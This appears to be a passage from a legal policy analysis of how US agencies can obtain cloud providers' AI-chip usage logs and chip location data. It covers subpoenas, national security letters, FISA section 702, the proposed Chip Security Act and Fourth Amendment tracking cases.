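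Customers therefore depend largely on the provider. In the case behind the ACLU complaint, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent Google a customs summons on 4 February 2026 about a Canadian who had criticised President Trump online. Google notified him five days later and gave him 14 days to object. He objected, then sued in May when Google would not promise to withhold the records indefinitely.

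DHS had asked for "all available activity, connection, and transactional logs" from a period of about five months. The same wording in a demand to a cloud provider would cover the start-up's usage logs. The man's lawyers argue that the records have nothing to do with customs, because he imported and exported nothing in that period and had not entered the United States since 2015. They also argue that the Stored Communications Act bars DHS from getting most of the records with a subpoena.

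Customs officials also used the same law in 2017 to try to identify an anonymous Twitter user, but withdrew the summons within 24 hours after Twitter sued. The DHS inspector general later found that many customs officials did not understand the law, according to EFF (2026). EFF is suing for records of how DHS and its immigration agency have used the power since early 2025.

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Google, Reddit, Discord and Meta had received hundreds of DHS subpoenas in a few months. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of them. In August, DHS was still using the customs law to seek records on journalists and activists, according to the Raw Story article *Terror as Trump admin secretly seizes citizens' private records without judge's sign-off* (2026).

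Several people who went to court got the demand withdrawn. *Instagram ICE critic wins fight to stay anonymous as DHS backs down* (Belanger, 2026) reports one such case involving Meta. In March, DHS also withdrew a summons to Reddit that had come with a request for secrecy, according to the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *DHS Withdraws Summons in Resounding Win for First Amendment Rights* (2026). The withdrawals protected those users but kept judges from ruling on whether the summonses were lawful. They do not help a customer whose provider complies without giving notice.

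After withdrawing a subpoena, the government can still try another route. By May 2026 the Justice Department was using subpoenas in criminal investigations to seek from Reddit and X the names, addresses and banking details of at least two anonymous critics. The Stored Communications Act would not have stopped those requests, because names, addresses and payment details are on its basic list.

### What First Choice adds

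In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge some subpoenas early. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of donors to a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. According to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026), the state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether the group had misled them about offering abortions.

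On 29 April 2026, all nine justices held that the group could sue in federal court even though no court had yet enforced the subpoena. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the demand itself was an injury because it would discourage donations. Gorsuch wrote that this was true even if only government officials would see the donors' names, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026).

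The First Choice ruling could help a political group that rents chips, if an agency demands logs that name the members who ran each job. The group would have a harder case if the agency served only the provider, because First Choice was served directly and knew about the subpoena. The start-up would gain less, since a demand for its chip-hours doesn't obviously discourage anyone from speaking or joining a group. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the decision a potentially powerful tool for recipients, especially when a demand burdens speech or association. But the Court decided only that First Choice could sue, and sent the case back without striking down the subpoena.

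### An export investigation of the start-up's provider

Suppose the start-up's provider bought 5,000 AI chips for a data centre in Ohio. BIS gets a tip that the provider sent 1,000 of them to China without a licence just before the start-up's 60-day run. BIS doesn't suspect the start-up, but its usage log could test the tip. If the log shows 4,096 different chips from that purchase running in Ohio, the number that could have been in China is at most:

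5,000 − 4,096 = 904

The tip would then be at least partly wrong. If the log showed only 4,000 chips running, the tip would look stronger.

BIS starts with a voluntary request. The provider can hand over its own invoices, shipping papers and inventory, but the Stored Communications Act generally forbids it from volunteering the start-up's records. Once BIS has asked for records, even informally, the export rules forbid a company to destroy them, so a provider that normally deletes its readings after 30 days would have to keep any that BIS requested.

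BIS then serves a subpoena for the provider's papers, the start-up's account details and the minute-by-minute logs. The provider must produce its own papers and the basic account details but should refuse to produce the logs. It could instead offer a list of the serial numbers running in Ohio, without customer names. It would have a good argument that the list describes its own equipment and not a customer, though no court is known to have decided the point.

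If BIS asked a judge to enforce the whole subpoena, it would probably pass the *Oklahoma Press* test. BIS has a lawful purpose, the logs are relevant, and a request for 60 days at one site is specific enough. The judge should still refuse to enforce the demand for the logs, because the Act requires more than a subpoena.

BIS could test the tip in other ways. It could subpoena the start-up's own copy of the logs, or ask the chip maker for serial numbers and any warranty claims from China. Wilful export violations are also crimes, so a prosecutor could seek a section 2703(d) order for the provider's logs if the tip was detailed enough.

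If BIS dealt only with the provider, the start-up might never know. Even if it found out, it would have trouble suing BIS, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the general law for challenging federal agencies in court. The start-up could still ask to join an enforcement case or bring a constitutional claim.

BIS would have to keep the records from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce found that releasing them was in the national interest. But the U.S. Code requires officials to share relevant information with other agencies that enforce export controls, subject to protections for intelligence and law enforcement sources. It also lets them share the records, case by case, with agencies that have no role in enforcement.

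## What can intelligence and national security agencies get?

Intelligence agencies have one broad power over cloud providers, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which they may use only to target foreigners abroad. Congress let section 702 expire in June 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027 under an earlier court approval. The other national security powers cover few compute usage records. For example, investigators can obtain less from a cloud provider with a national security letter than with an ordinary criminal subpoena.

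Nationality therefore matters much more here than in a criminal or regulatory investigation. Suppose a company based in Singapore rents another 4,096 chips from the start-up's provider in Ohio. The two customers' usage logs would look much the same, but US agencies could get the Singapore company's more easily.

### National security letters

A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI issues without a judge's approval. The main statute for communications companies is the U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*. The FBI director, a senior headquarters official or the special agent in charge of a field office must sign the letter and certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation into international terrorism or spying. The letter must also identify a particular person, entity, phone number or account, so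 the FBI couldn't use one to ask who rented more than 4,000 chips.

The FBI may use a national security letter to request a customer's name, address, length of service and "toll billing records", the old term for charges for phone calls. The statute also mentions "electronic communication transactional records", but not in the clause that lists what the FBI may request. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, includes such records in its description of the letters. Justice Department lawyers took a narrower view in 2008, concluding that the FBI may request only the four listed items, though toll records could include similar records for other kinds of communication.

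Even that reading probably wouldn't cover chip-hours, which are billed for processing and not for sending messages. The FBI also can't use the letter to get the start-up's card number from the cloud provider, although prosecutors can get it with a grand jury subpoena. The FBI could send a different kind of letter to the start-up's bank for its financial records, which would show what the start-up paid the provider.

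The main advantage of a national security letter for the FBI is secrecy. Under the Stored Communications Act, a judge decides whether to gag a provider, but with a national security letter the FBI can impose the gag itself. A senior official must certify that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The provider may still tell its lawyer and the staff it needs to comply.

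The U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information* lets a provider ask a federal district court to set aside a national security letter that is unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful. To contest the letter's gag, the provider can go to court or notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a judge for a secrecy order. The customer doesn't know about the letter, so in practice only the provider can object.

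### Is a chip-rental company covered?

The national security letter statute applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider". Congress left remote computing services out of this statute, although it covered them alongside electronic communication services elsewhere in the same chapter of the U.S. Code. A company that only rents out processing power could therefore argue that the FBI has no power to send it a letter.

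The statute's exception for libraries supports that argument. A library that offers internet access isn't covered unless it provides an "electronic communication service" as the wiretap law defines it, which suggests that the same definition decides who else is covered.

The FBI could answer that customers use a rented cluster to send and receive data, since they reach it over the internet and its machines constantly exchange messages. But that reading would make almost any online business a communications provider. Kerr's test for the Stored Communications Act also favours the chip-rental company. There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that a court would agree with the company.

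Few large providers could use this argument for their whole business, because most also sell email, messaging or networking. A specialist AI cloud has a better case. It also has a reason to make it, because if the letter doesn't bind the company, the Stored Communications Act forbids it from voluntarily giving the government a customer's name.

### The business-records power

FISA also lets the government ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears applications in secret, to order a company to produce business records. From 2001 this power covered "any tangible thing" relevant to a qualifying investigation, which could have included a cloud provider's full usage logs. Most of this power lapsed on 15 March 2020.

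For newer investigations, the 1998 version applies again. It covers only four kinds of business:

- common carriers, such as airlines and bus companies
- hotels and other public accommodation
- physical storage facilities
- vehicle rental companies

The government must also give specific facts suggesting that the person the records concern is a foreign power or its agent. Previously, it only had to show that the records were relevant to the investigation.

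A cloud provider is none of these businesses. A colocation landlord only loosely resembles a physical storage facility, because customers put their own chips in its building to run them rather than store them. The government could still try to call it one. The power is a much better fit for companies that ship or store chips before installation, and their records could show where the chips went.

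The broader version still applies to investigations and offences that began before 15 March 2020. If the FBI opened an investigation of a foreign spy network in 2018, it could still ask the court for a cloud customer's logs today. The Stored Communications Act might not prevent this. In 2008 the court held that the FBI could use the power to get phone records that the Act otherwise restricts, partly because it could already get such records with a national security letter. That reasoning is weaker for chip readings, which the FBI can't get with a letter.

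The government obtains few of these orders. ODNI counted six in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025, all under the older, broader version of the law. But the three 2025 orders produced records containing an estimated 268,369 identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, so one order can expose information about many people who are not its target.

### Whom section 702 may target

Section 702 lets the government collect foreign intelligence inside the United States, with compulsory help from US companies, without a court order for each target. The target must be a non-US person whom officials reasonably believe to be outside the country. The process works as follows:

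1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of intelligence they want, and set rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' information.
2. The surveillance court reviews the certification and the rules, normally once a year. It doesn't approve individual targets.
3. The government sends directives to the companies whose help it needs.
4. Analysts choose a target and a "selector" that the target uses, such as an email address. They must explain in writing why the user is probably a foreigner abroad who has or will receive foreign intelligence.
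5. The company provides the data.

The Singapore company could be a target even though its rented chips are in Ohio, because the test is the target's location. It needn't be suspected of a crime or of working for a foreign government, but the information the agencies seek must fall within an approved certification. By the end of 2025 the court had approved certifications on foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and drugs. A private robotics company would fit if, for example, analysts expected its account to reveal work for a foreign military, but training a large model would not be enough on its own.

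The statute refers to acquiring "foreign intelligence information", a term broad enough to include stored code and probably usage logs, though the agencies' public descriptions focus on phone calls, emails and other communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that Apple's list of what FISA court orders can require includes cloud files, subscriber information and connection records. This list makes it plausible that agencies also ask for account data under section 702, but it isn't evidence that they have asked for chip readings.

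The start-up can't be a target, because a company incorporated in the United States is a US person. The government may not target a foreigner as a pretext for collecting information about a particular person in the United States. But if the start-up emails a targeted investor in Singapore, the agencies can keep both sides of the conversation, subject to their handling rules. The FBI can later search the collected communications for the start-up's name without a warrant. It used 7,413 search terms for US persons in 2025, up from 5,518 the year before.

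### The data-centre dispute

Before 2024, section 702 covered phone carriers, electronic communication services, remote computing services and any other "communication service provider" with access to communications. A provider that rents out AI chips was therefore probably already covered as a remote computing service, even if it could refuse a national security letter.

A 2022 ruling, which reportedly concerned data centres, rejected the government's argument that a company met the definition because it provided a communication service or had the necessary access to communications. The appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023 and said it was up to lawmakers to close any gap that Congress had left by accident.

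Congress broadened the definition of "electronic communication service provider" in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The new definition adds any service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. A company no longer has to be in the communications business or have access to the communications themselves, as long as it has access to the equipment. Congress excluded businesses that serve primarily as public accommodations, dwellings, community facilities or food service establishments.

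This definition covers a colocation landlord if its staff can enter the server halls. Read literally, it might also cover a firm that repairs the servers or guards the building. Critics such as Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government could force almost anyone with access to a server, cable or router to help it. The exclusions strengthen their point, because Congress would have had little need to exempt restaurants if the definition covered only data centres.

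The government said it needed the change for very few companies, and the Justice Department told senators in April 2024 that it would apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case. Congress couldn't easily name that type of service in the law because it was classified. Supporters could also point out that the definition governs who must help and doesn't change the limits on targets, so the government still couldn't make a landlord in Ohio help target the start-up.

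That answers the concern that the change made more Americans lawful targets, but not the concern about who can be forced to help in secret. The department's promise doesn't bind later administrations as a statute would. In 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved wording to tie the definition to the court case, but Congress didn't enact it. A 2026 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee would also narrow the definition.

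For compute usage records, the wider definition matters most when a foreign customer owns the chips and rents only space and power. The landlord then has no detailed usage logs to hand over, but it could let agents connect equipment to the customer's network lines. If the traffic is encrypted, the agents might learn little more than its volume and destination.

### How section 702 lapsed

The 2024 law kept section 702 in force for two years, until 20 April 2026. Two days before the deadline, President Trump signed a short extension (Kim, *Trump Signs FISA Extension Bill Into Law, White House Says*, 2026). The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that included new criminal penalties for abuse (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate declined to take it up, and Congress passed a second short extension on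 30 April (The Washington Times, 2026).

The main dispute was whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead ODNI briefly also cost the law Democratic support, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). On 5 June a procedural vote failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined Democrats in opposing it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Six days later the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198. The bill needed a two-thirds majority but fell short of a simple majority, according to *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026).

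Section 702 expired on 12 June with the rest of FISA's Title VII, which included the wider provider definition. Title VII also required a court order to target Americans abroad, so the lapse removed some protections as well as powers.

### The law as it stands

Collection under Section 702 didn't stop in June because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, existing orders, authorisations and directives remain in force until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, in an order that is still secret. Sledge gives the certification's last day as 17 March 2027.

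A provider with an existing directive must therefore keep complying, and the court can hold it in contempt if it refuses. It also keeps its protection from lawsuits, without which customers could sue it under the Stored Communications Act. In 2008 the same court read a similar clause in an earlier surveillance law as keeping directives in force after that law expired.

It is less clear whether the government can now send a first directive to a new company. The March authorisation survives, which helps the government's case. But the Congressional Research Service describes the clause as preserving directives already in effect when the law lapsed. A landlord that received its first directive in December 2026 could object on that ground before the surveillance court.

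If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after March 2027. To get one, it will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. That would protect the Singapore company far better than section 702 does, because a private business isn't a foreign power merely for being foreign. An exception covers technical intelligence from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls, but it wouldn't apply to chips in a US provider's building.

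Congress may still restore the law before then. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked it to, and supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). A coalition of privacy groups opposed that plan, arguing that Congress should debate reforms openly (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). As of early December, Congress had not restored section 702. The warrant requirement that reformers want would cover only searches for Americans' communications, so it would help the start-up if its emails were in the database, but not the Singapore company.

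### What agencies are known to have done

The table compares what each power allows with what ODNI has published about its use. "Older cases" are those that still qualify for the pre-2020 version of the business-records power.

| Power | US start-up | Singapore company | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security letter | Name, address and length of service, if the provider is covered | The same | 8,865 to 11,158 letters a year in 2023–25, under all the letter statutes |
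| Business records, newer cases | Nothing from a cloud provider | Nothing from a cloud provider | No orders identified |
| Business records, older cases | Possibly full logs, in a terrorism or spying investigation | Possibly full logs, in a foreign intelligence investigation | Three orders in 2025 |
| Section 702 | Only what agencies collect through a foreign target | Content and probably usage logs | About 349,823 targets in 2025 |
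| Individual FISA surveillance or search order | Content, on probable cause that it is a foreign power's agent | Content, on probable cause that it is a foreign power or its agent | About 606 targets in 2025, 49 of them US persons |

None of these figures measures how often agencies sought records from cloud providers, let alone records of AI training. The number of section 702 targets rose by about 20% from 2024 to 2025, but ODNI doesn't publish a breakdown by type of company or record. No agency is publicly known to have used any of these powers to get a customer's chip usage logs.

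The data-centre case is the closest known example, but the published opinions don't reveal which customers the government was interested in or what data it wanted.

The Singapore company could gain some protection by renting the chips through a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware. The subsidiary would normally be a US person, so the government couldn't target it under section 702. But the government could still target the parent company or its engineers in Singapore, and collect whatever they sent to or received from the Ohio cluster.

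## Does the government need a warrant for chip location data?

The government probably doesn't need a warrant for location data from a chip in a data centre. The Fourth Amendment protects people's movements, and a chip in a server rack stays in place. A chip in someone's home is different, because the Supreme Court has treated tracking an object inside a house as a search since 1984.

There may soon be much more chip location data. Congress is close to requiring location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad, to catch smuggling to China.

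### How a ping places a chip

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. GPS is a poor way to do this, because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. One team of researchers built a working GPS spoofer for about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

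The leading alternative measures delay. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message, or ping, and times the round trip. The chip answers using a secret key that no other chip has, which proves that it sent the reply.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal took about 5 ms each way, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

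5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. But the chip could be much closer than 1,000 km, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS cites a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, through Stockholm and Munich, to cover a straight-line distance of about 7,500 km. Detours and congestion make the circle bigger. The owner can also make it bigger by deliberately slowing the reply, but that would itself look suspicious.

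To make a chip seem closer than it is, a smuggler has to send signals faster than the assumed speed, perhaps over uncongested private fibre, or take over a landmark. The landmark's operator could respond by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The same 10 ms would then give a limit of 1,500 km. But IAPS estimates that perhaps more than half of honest chips would fail this check because their connections are too slow.

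Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be inside all their circles at once. The result is still crude next to phone data:

| Method | Typical precision |
|---|---|
| GPS | 3–100 metres |
| Google's Location History, in *Chatrie* | About 20 metres |
| Phone network, in cities | 50–500 metres |
| Delay-based verification | 10–1,000 km |

Even a circle with a 10 km radius covers about 314 square kilometres, roughly 30 times the area of the largest cell-site sector in *Carpenter*. A circle with a 1,000 km radius has 2.5 billion times the area of Location History's circle around a phone.

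The method is cheap by industry standards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The paper also notes that a chip can't answer a ping until it is installed and connected, so a smuggler could divert a crate in transit without the system detecting it.

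### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to the bill history on wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page. The table compares the original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*) with the committee's version as described in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and news reports.

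| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips? | Advanced chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country | The same |
| What must they have? | A mechanism that verifies location | A mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion, such as audits, company attestations or pings |
| Deadline for the rule | 180 days | One year |
| When must a company report to BIS? | When a licence holder gets credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or suffered tampering | When the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, with time allowed for checks and repairs |
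| Can the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and user? | Yes, if it chooses | Yes, if it chooses |

The Commerce Department would choose among the mechanisms in the committee's version, so the Act might not lead to pings. Neither version applies to chips that stay in the United States. The Act would not cover the start-up's 4,096 chips in Ohio, but an American provider that shipped its own chips to Norway would have to comply.

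The new reporting trigger is broader than the old one. In 2025 a company had to report when it learned that something was wrong, but under the committee's version, a chip that merely stops responding could lead to a report. If the system used the strictest speed limit and half of the chips that had never moved failed the location check, BIS could receive many reports about them. The time allowed for repairs would prevent some of these reports.

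The Act is now part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it along with two other chip bills. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed and that the text of the package could appear within days. The package will not become law until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, and the wording could still change.

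The other two bills deal less with location. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in overseas data centres, which would give agencies a new reason to ask who rents the chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips.

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including NVIDIA, has called even the current bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says NVIDIA's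 representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

On 30 November NVIDIA announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring service. Faisal reports that the service can track processors for US government audits. Some chip location data will therefore exist whatever Congress does.

### Who would hold the data?

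The 2025 text doesn't specify who must run the landmarks or store the results. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers run them and that BIS periodically ask exporters or users to start a check. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, favours an independent operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also calls for a single body to know where each chip should be, even after the chip has changed hands several times.

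Under both plans, the operator could build a location history for every chip, and BIS could ask for it with an export subpoena. The Commerce Department would also learn about particular chips from the failure reports. If it used its option to keep a record, it would have its own list of where every exported chip was and who was using it.

Supporters of the Act say it poses little risk to privacy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, and that NVIDIA and others already collect much more revealing data, such as power use and temperature. This is true of the ping, which doesn't show what a chip is computing. The group also says the Act "does not permit government surveillance". The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* similarly says that companies need only detect and report possible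 diversion. Both descriptions fit the failure reports but are hard to reconcile with the optional government record of every chip and its user. Rehman, who thinks the Act is too weak, wants that record to be mandatory.

According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, critics have compared location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government plan for an encryption chip with a back door for officials. The comparison is weak for a ping, since a landmark can't read anything on the chip. It is stronger for the second stage of the 2025 bill, which directed the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how a smuggled chip functions. Checking workloads could reveal what a customer is doing. The 2025 text directed the department to prioritise confidentiality in that second stage, but not in the location checks or the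 record.

Hoefer, who works in government relations, objects on different grounds in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, arguing that tracking would add security vulnerabilities and costs for trusted American companies while doing little to stop Chinese developers. Hoefer favours better vetting of customers and more monitoring of cloud infrastructure. That monitoring could easily be worse for a cloud customer's privacy than a location ping.

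### A rack and a spare room

*Chatrie* protects records of where a person's phone has been, because the phone goes where its owner goes. A chip in a data centre doesn't travel with anyone. A year of pings from the start-up's cluster would show that 4,096 chips were somewhere around Ohio every day, but not where the founder slept or worshipped. The start-up would also struggle to claim any right in the chips' location, because it doesn't own them. The provider does own them, but as a company it has a weaker claim to privacy than a person does.

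The warrant question is harder when the chip is in a home. Suppose the lone researcher buys a workstation with an AI chip and keeps it in a spare room, and the chip maker logs a ping every hour. Each ping places the chip only within a 10 km circle, which contains thousands of homes in most cities, so the log can't show that the workstation is in the researcher's home. The government would argue that the log therefore reveals nothing about the home.

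That argument is good but not conclusive. In *Carpenter*, the government also argued that its data were too imprecise to matter, and the Supreme Court replied that police could combine them with other information to work out where someone had been. An agency with the pings and the delivery address could infer that the workstation was probably still in the spare room. But that inference relies mostly on the delivery address, and sales records get little protection.

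The researcher's case is stronger if the machine moves. The log from a chip in a laptop might show a week in another city or a month abroad. *Chatrie* left no exception for small amounts of phone location data, and a court might treat location data from a laptop that travels with its owner the same way. Or it might decide that locating a chip within a circle 10 km across is different from locating a phone on a particular street. No court is known to have ruled on this.

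### Beepers in drums

The Supreme Court has twice considered trackers that officers hid in an object before the suspect received it. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers suspected a man of buying chloroform to make drugs, so they put a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform with the seller's consent. They followed the drum to a cabin by car and by the beeper's signal. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. It left open whether "dragnet" tracking, covering anyone at any time, might be different.

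In *United States v. Karo* (1984), an informant sold the suspects a can of ether with a beeper inside. The Court held that handing over the can was neither a search nor a seizure, since the beeper had not yet conveyed any private information. But using the beeper to learn that the can was inside a private house was a search, because officers could not have seen that from the street.

The can was also kept in rented storage lockers. The beeper wasn't precise enough to identify the locker, so agents found it by the smell of ether. The Court said the result would have been different if the beeper had identified the locker. This could matter today to companies that keep their chips in locked cages in a shared data centre, because a modern tracker might be precise enough to identify the cage, though a ping is not.

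US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). If the manufacturer agrees and agents add the tracker before the sale, under *Knotts* they can probably follow the crate along public roads to the data centre door without a warrant. If the crate ends up in a house, they need a warrant to keep reading the signal. The federal rule for these warrants allows up to 45 days of tracking before agents must ask a judge for more time.

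The timing of the installation matters because of *United States v. Jones* (2012). Officers attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep that Antoine Jones was already using and followed it for 28 days. The Court held that they had conducted a search by physically intruding on his property to get information. Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished *Karo* because the defendant there had accepted the can with the beeper already in it. Five justices also thought that long-term GPS tracking could violate a person's expectation of privacy even without a physical intrusion, which later helped Carpenter.

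A location check in a new chip looks more like *Karo*, because the buyer gets the chip with the feature already in it and may even know about it. But in *Karo* the can's owner had agreed to the beeper, while a manufacturer under a legal mandate has no choice, so a court might treat the manufacturer as the government's agent.

The question is harder for older chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that makers could add the location feature to them through a firmware update, which changes a chip's built-in software. If the government ordered NVIDIA to update chips that customers already owned, a customer could argue that the update was a trespass, like attaching the GPS tracker to the Jeep in *Jones*. The government would answer that nobody had touched the chip. In a separate opinion in *Jones*, Alito asked whether police would commit a trespass if they used a radio signal to secretly switch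 on a car's built-in theft tracker. Scalia replied that signals without a trespass would fall under the ordinary test of reasonable expectations of privacy. That test favours the government when the chip is in a data centre rack.

The chances below are rough guesses at whether a federal appeals court would require a warrant in a criminal investigation inside the United States.

| What the government learns | Chance that it needs a warrant |
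|---|---|
| A ping places a rack-mounted chip within 1,000 km | Under 5% |
| A tracker hidden before sale shows two days of travel on public roads | About 5% |
| A chip maker's log places a home workstation within 10 km | About 15% |
| A chip maker's log shows months of a laptop's travels, to within 10 km | About 50% |
| A hidden tracker picks out one company's locked cage | About 60% |
| A hidden tracker shows that the chip is inside a home | Over 95% |

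### Trucks, scooters and boats

Those chances apply when agents track particular chips to solve a crime. The Chip Security Act would instead impose a rule on every covered chip, whoever owned it. The government has won most court cases over similar rules for vehicles.

The government's strongest precedent is about trucks. Federal rules limit how long truckers may drive, and paper logs were easy to falsify. In 2015 the Transportation Department required most trucks that had used such logs to carry a device that automatically records driving time and, at least once an hour while the truck is moving, its location to within about a mile. A drivers' association challenged the rule. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Department of Transportation* (2016), the Seventh Circuit held that the rule was lawful even if it involved a search, because trucking is a closely regulated industry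 in which the government can make reasonable inspections without a warrant.

The government could make a similar argument about chips, where paperwork has also failed. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly smuggled servers to China and set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A chip's location ping also reveals less than a truck's log.

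It is unclear whether AI chips count as a closely regulated industry. The Supreme Court listed four such industries in *Patel*, and trucking wasn't among them, but the Seventh Circuit treated it as one a year later. The federal government has regulated truckers' hours since the 1930s, whereas its broad controls on AI chip exports date from 2022 and cover exporting chips, not owning them. Someone who buys a workstation in Chicago might therefore be surprised by conditions that an exporter applying for a licence would expect.

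Los Angeles required scooter rental companies to send it the location of every scooter, without riders' names. A rider sued, arguing that the city could work out who had taken each trip. In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit also found no search, but for different reasons. It said that riders had voluntarily given their location to the rental company, and that a scooter passes from one rider to another, so its history doesn't show any one person's movements over time. *Chatrie* has weakened the first reason, but the second still holds and fits rented chips well, since a bank may use a chip one week and a biology lab may use it the next.

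Renting can also weaken a claim based on property. In *El-Nahal v. Yassky* (2016), a New York taxi driver challenged the city's compulsory GPS system and lost in the Second Circuit because he hadn't shown a property interest in the taxi at the time of the alleged intrusion. The start-up, which rents its chips, would face the same problem.

The government's main defeat was *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. Department of Commerce* (2023), which concerned charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico. The Commerce Department required the owners to install and pay for devices that reported each boat's position at least hourly, even on private trips. The Fifth Circuit struck down the rule because the fisheries law didn't authorise it and the department had failed to properly address the owners' privacy objections. The court had serious Fourth Amendment concerns but didn't need to decide whether the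 tracking was an unconstitutional search.

In 2024 a federal trial judge in Maine ruled the other way, upholding a rule that requires lobster boats to carry trackers that report about once a minute when the boat is moving. He treated lobster fishing as a closely regulated industry.

The boat case is relevant to chips mostly because it concerns an agency's authority to require location tracking. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department will have clear permission to require location checks on exported chips. The Act would not let it require them on chips that stay in the United States, and a court that agreed with the Fifth Circuit would probably reject a claim that a vaguer law does.

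Chip owners might not be able to use the boat owners' other argument, that the department ignored their objections, because export control decisions are exempt from that kind of challenge. But the exemption may not cover the Chip Security Act, which began as a separate law. The final wording of the defence bill could settle whether it does.

### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a ping?

The Stored Communications Act could protect chip location data even where the Fourth Amendment doesn't, but an exclusion from 1986 is an obstacle. The Act uses the wiretap law's definition of "electronic communication", which excludes "any communication from a tracking device". A tracking device is any electronic or mechanical device that "permits the tracking of the movement of a person or object".

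A chip that answers pings seems to fit those words, since it is an object and the pings can reveal that it has moved. The owner could object that Congress was thinking of beepers, and that a literal reading would make every phone and laptop a tracking device. Judges have disagreed about phones. In 2010 the Third Circuit held that the Act covered stored cell-site records from phone calls, partly because a call is a "wire communication" and the exclusion applies only to electronic ones. That reasoning wouldn't help a chip owner, because a ping contains no human voice and so isn't a wire communication.

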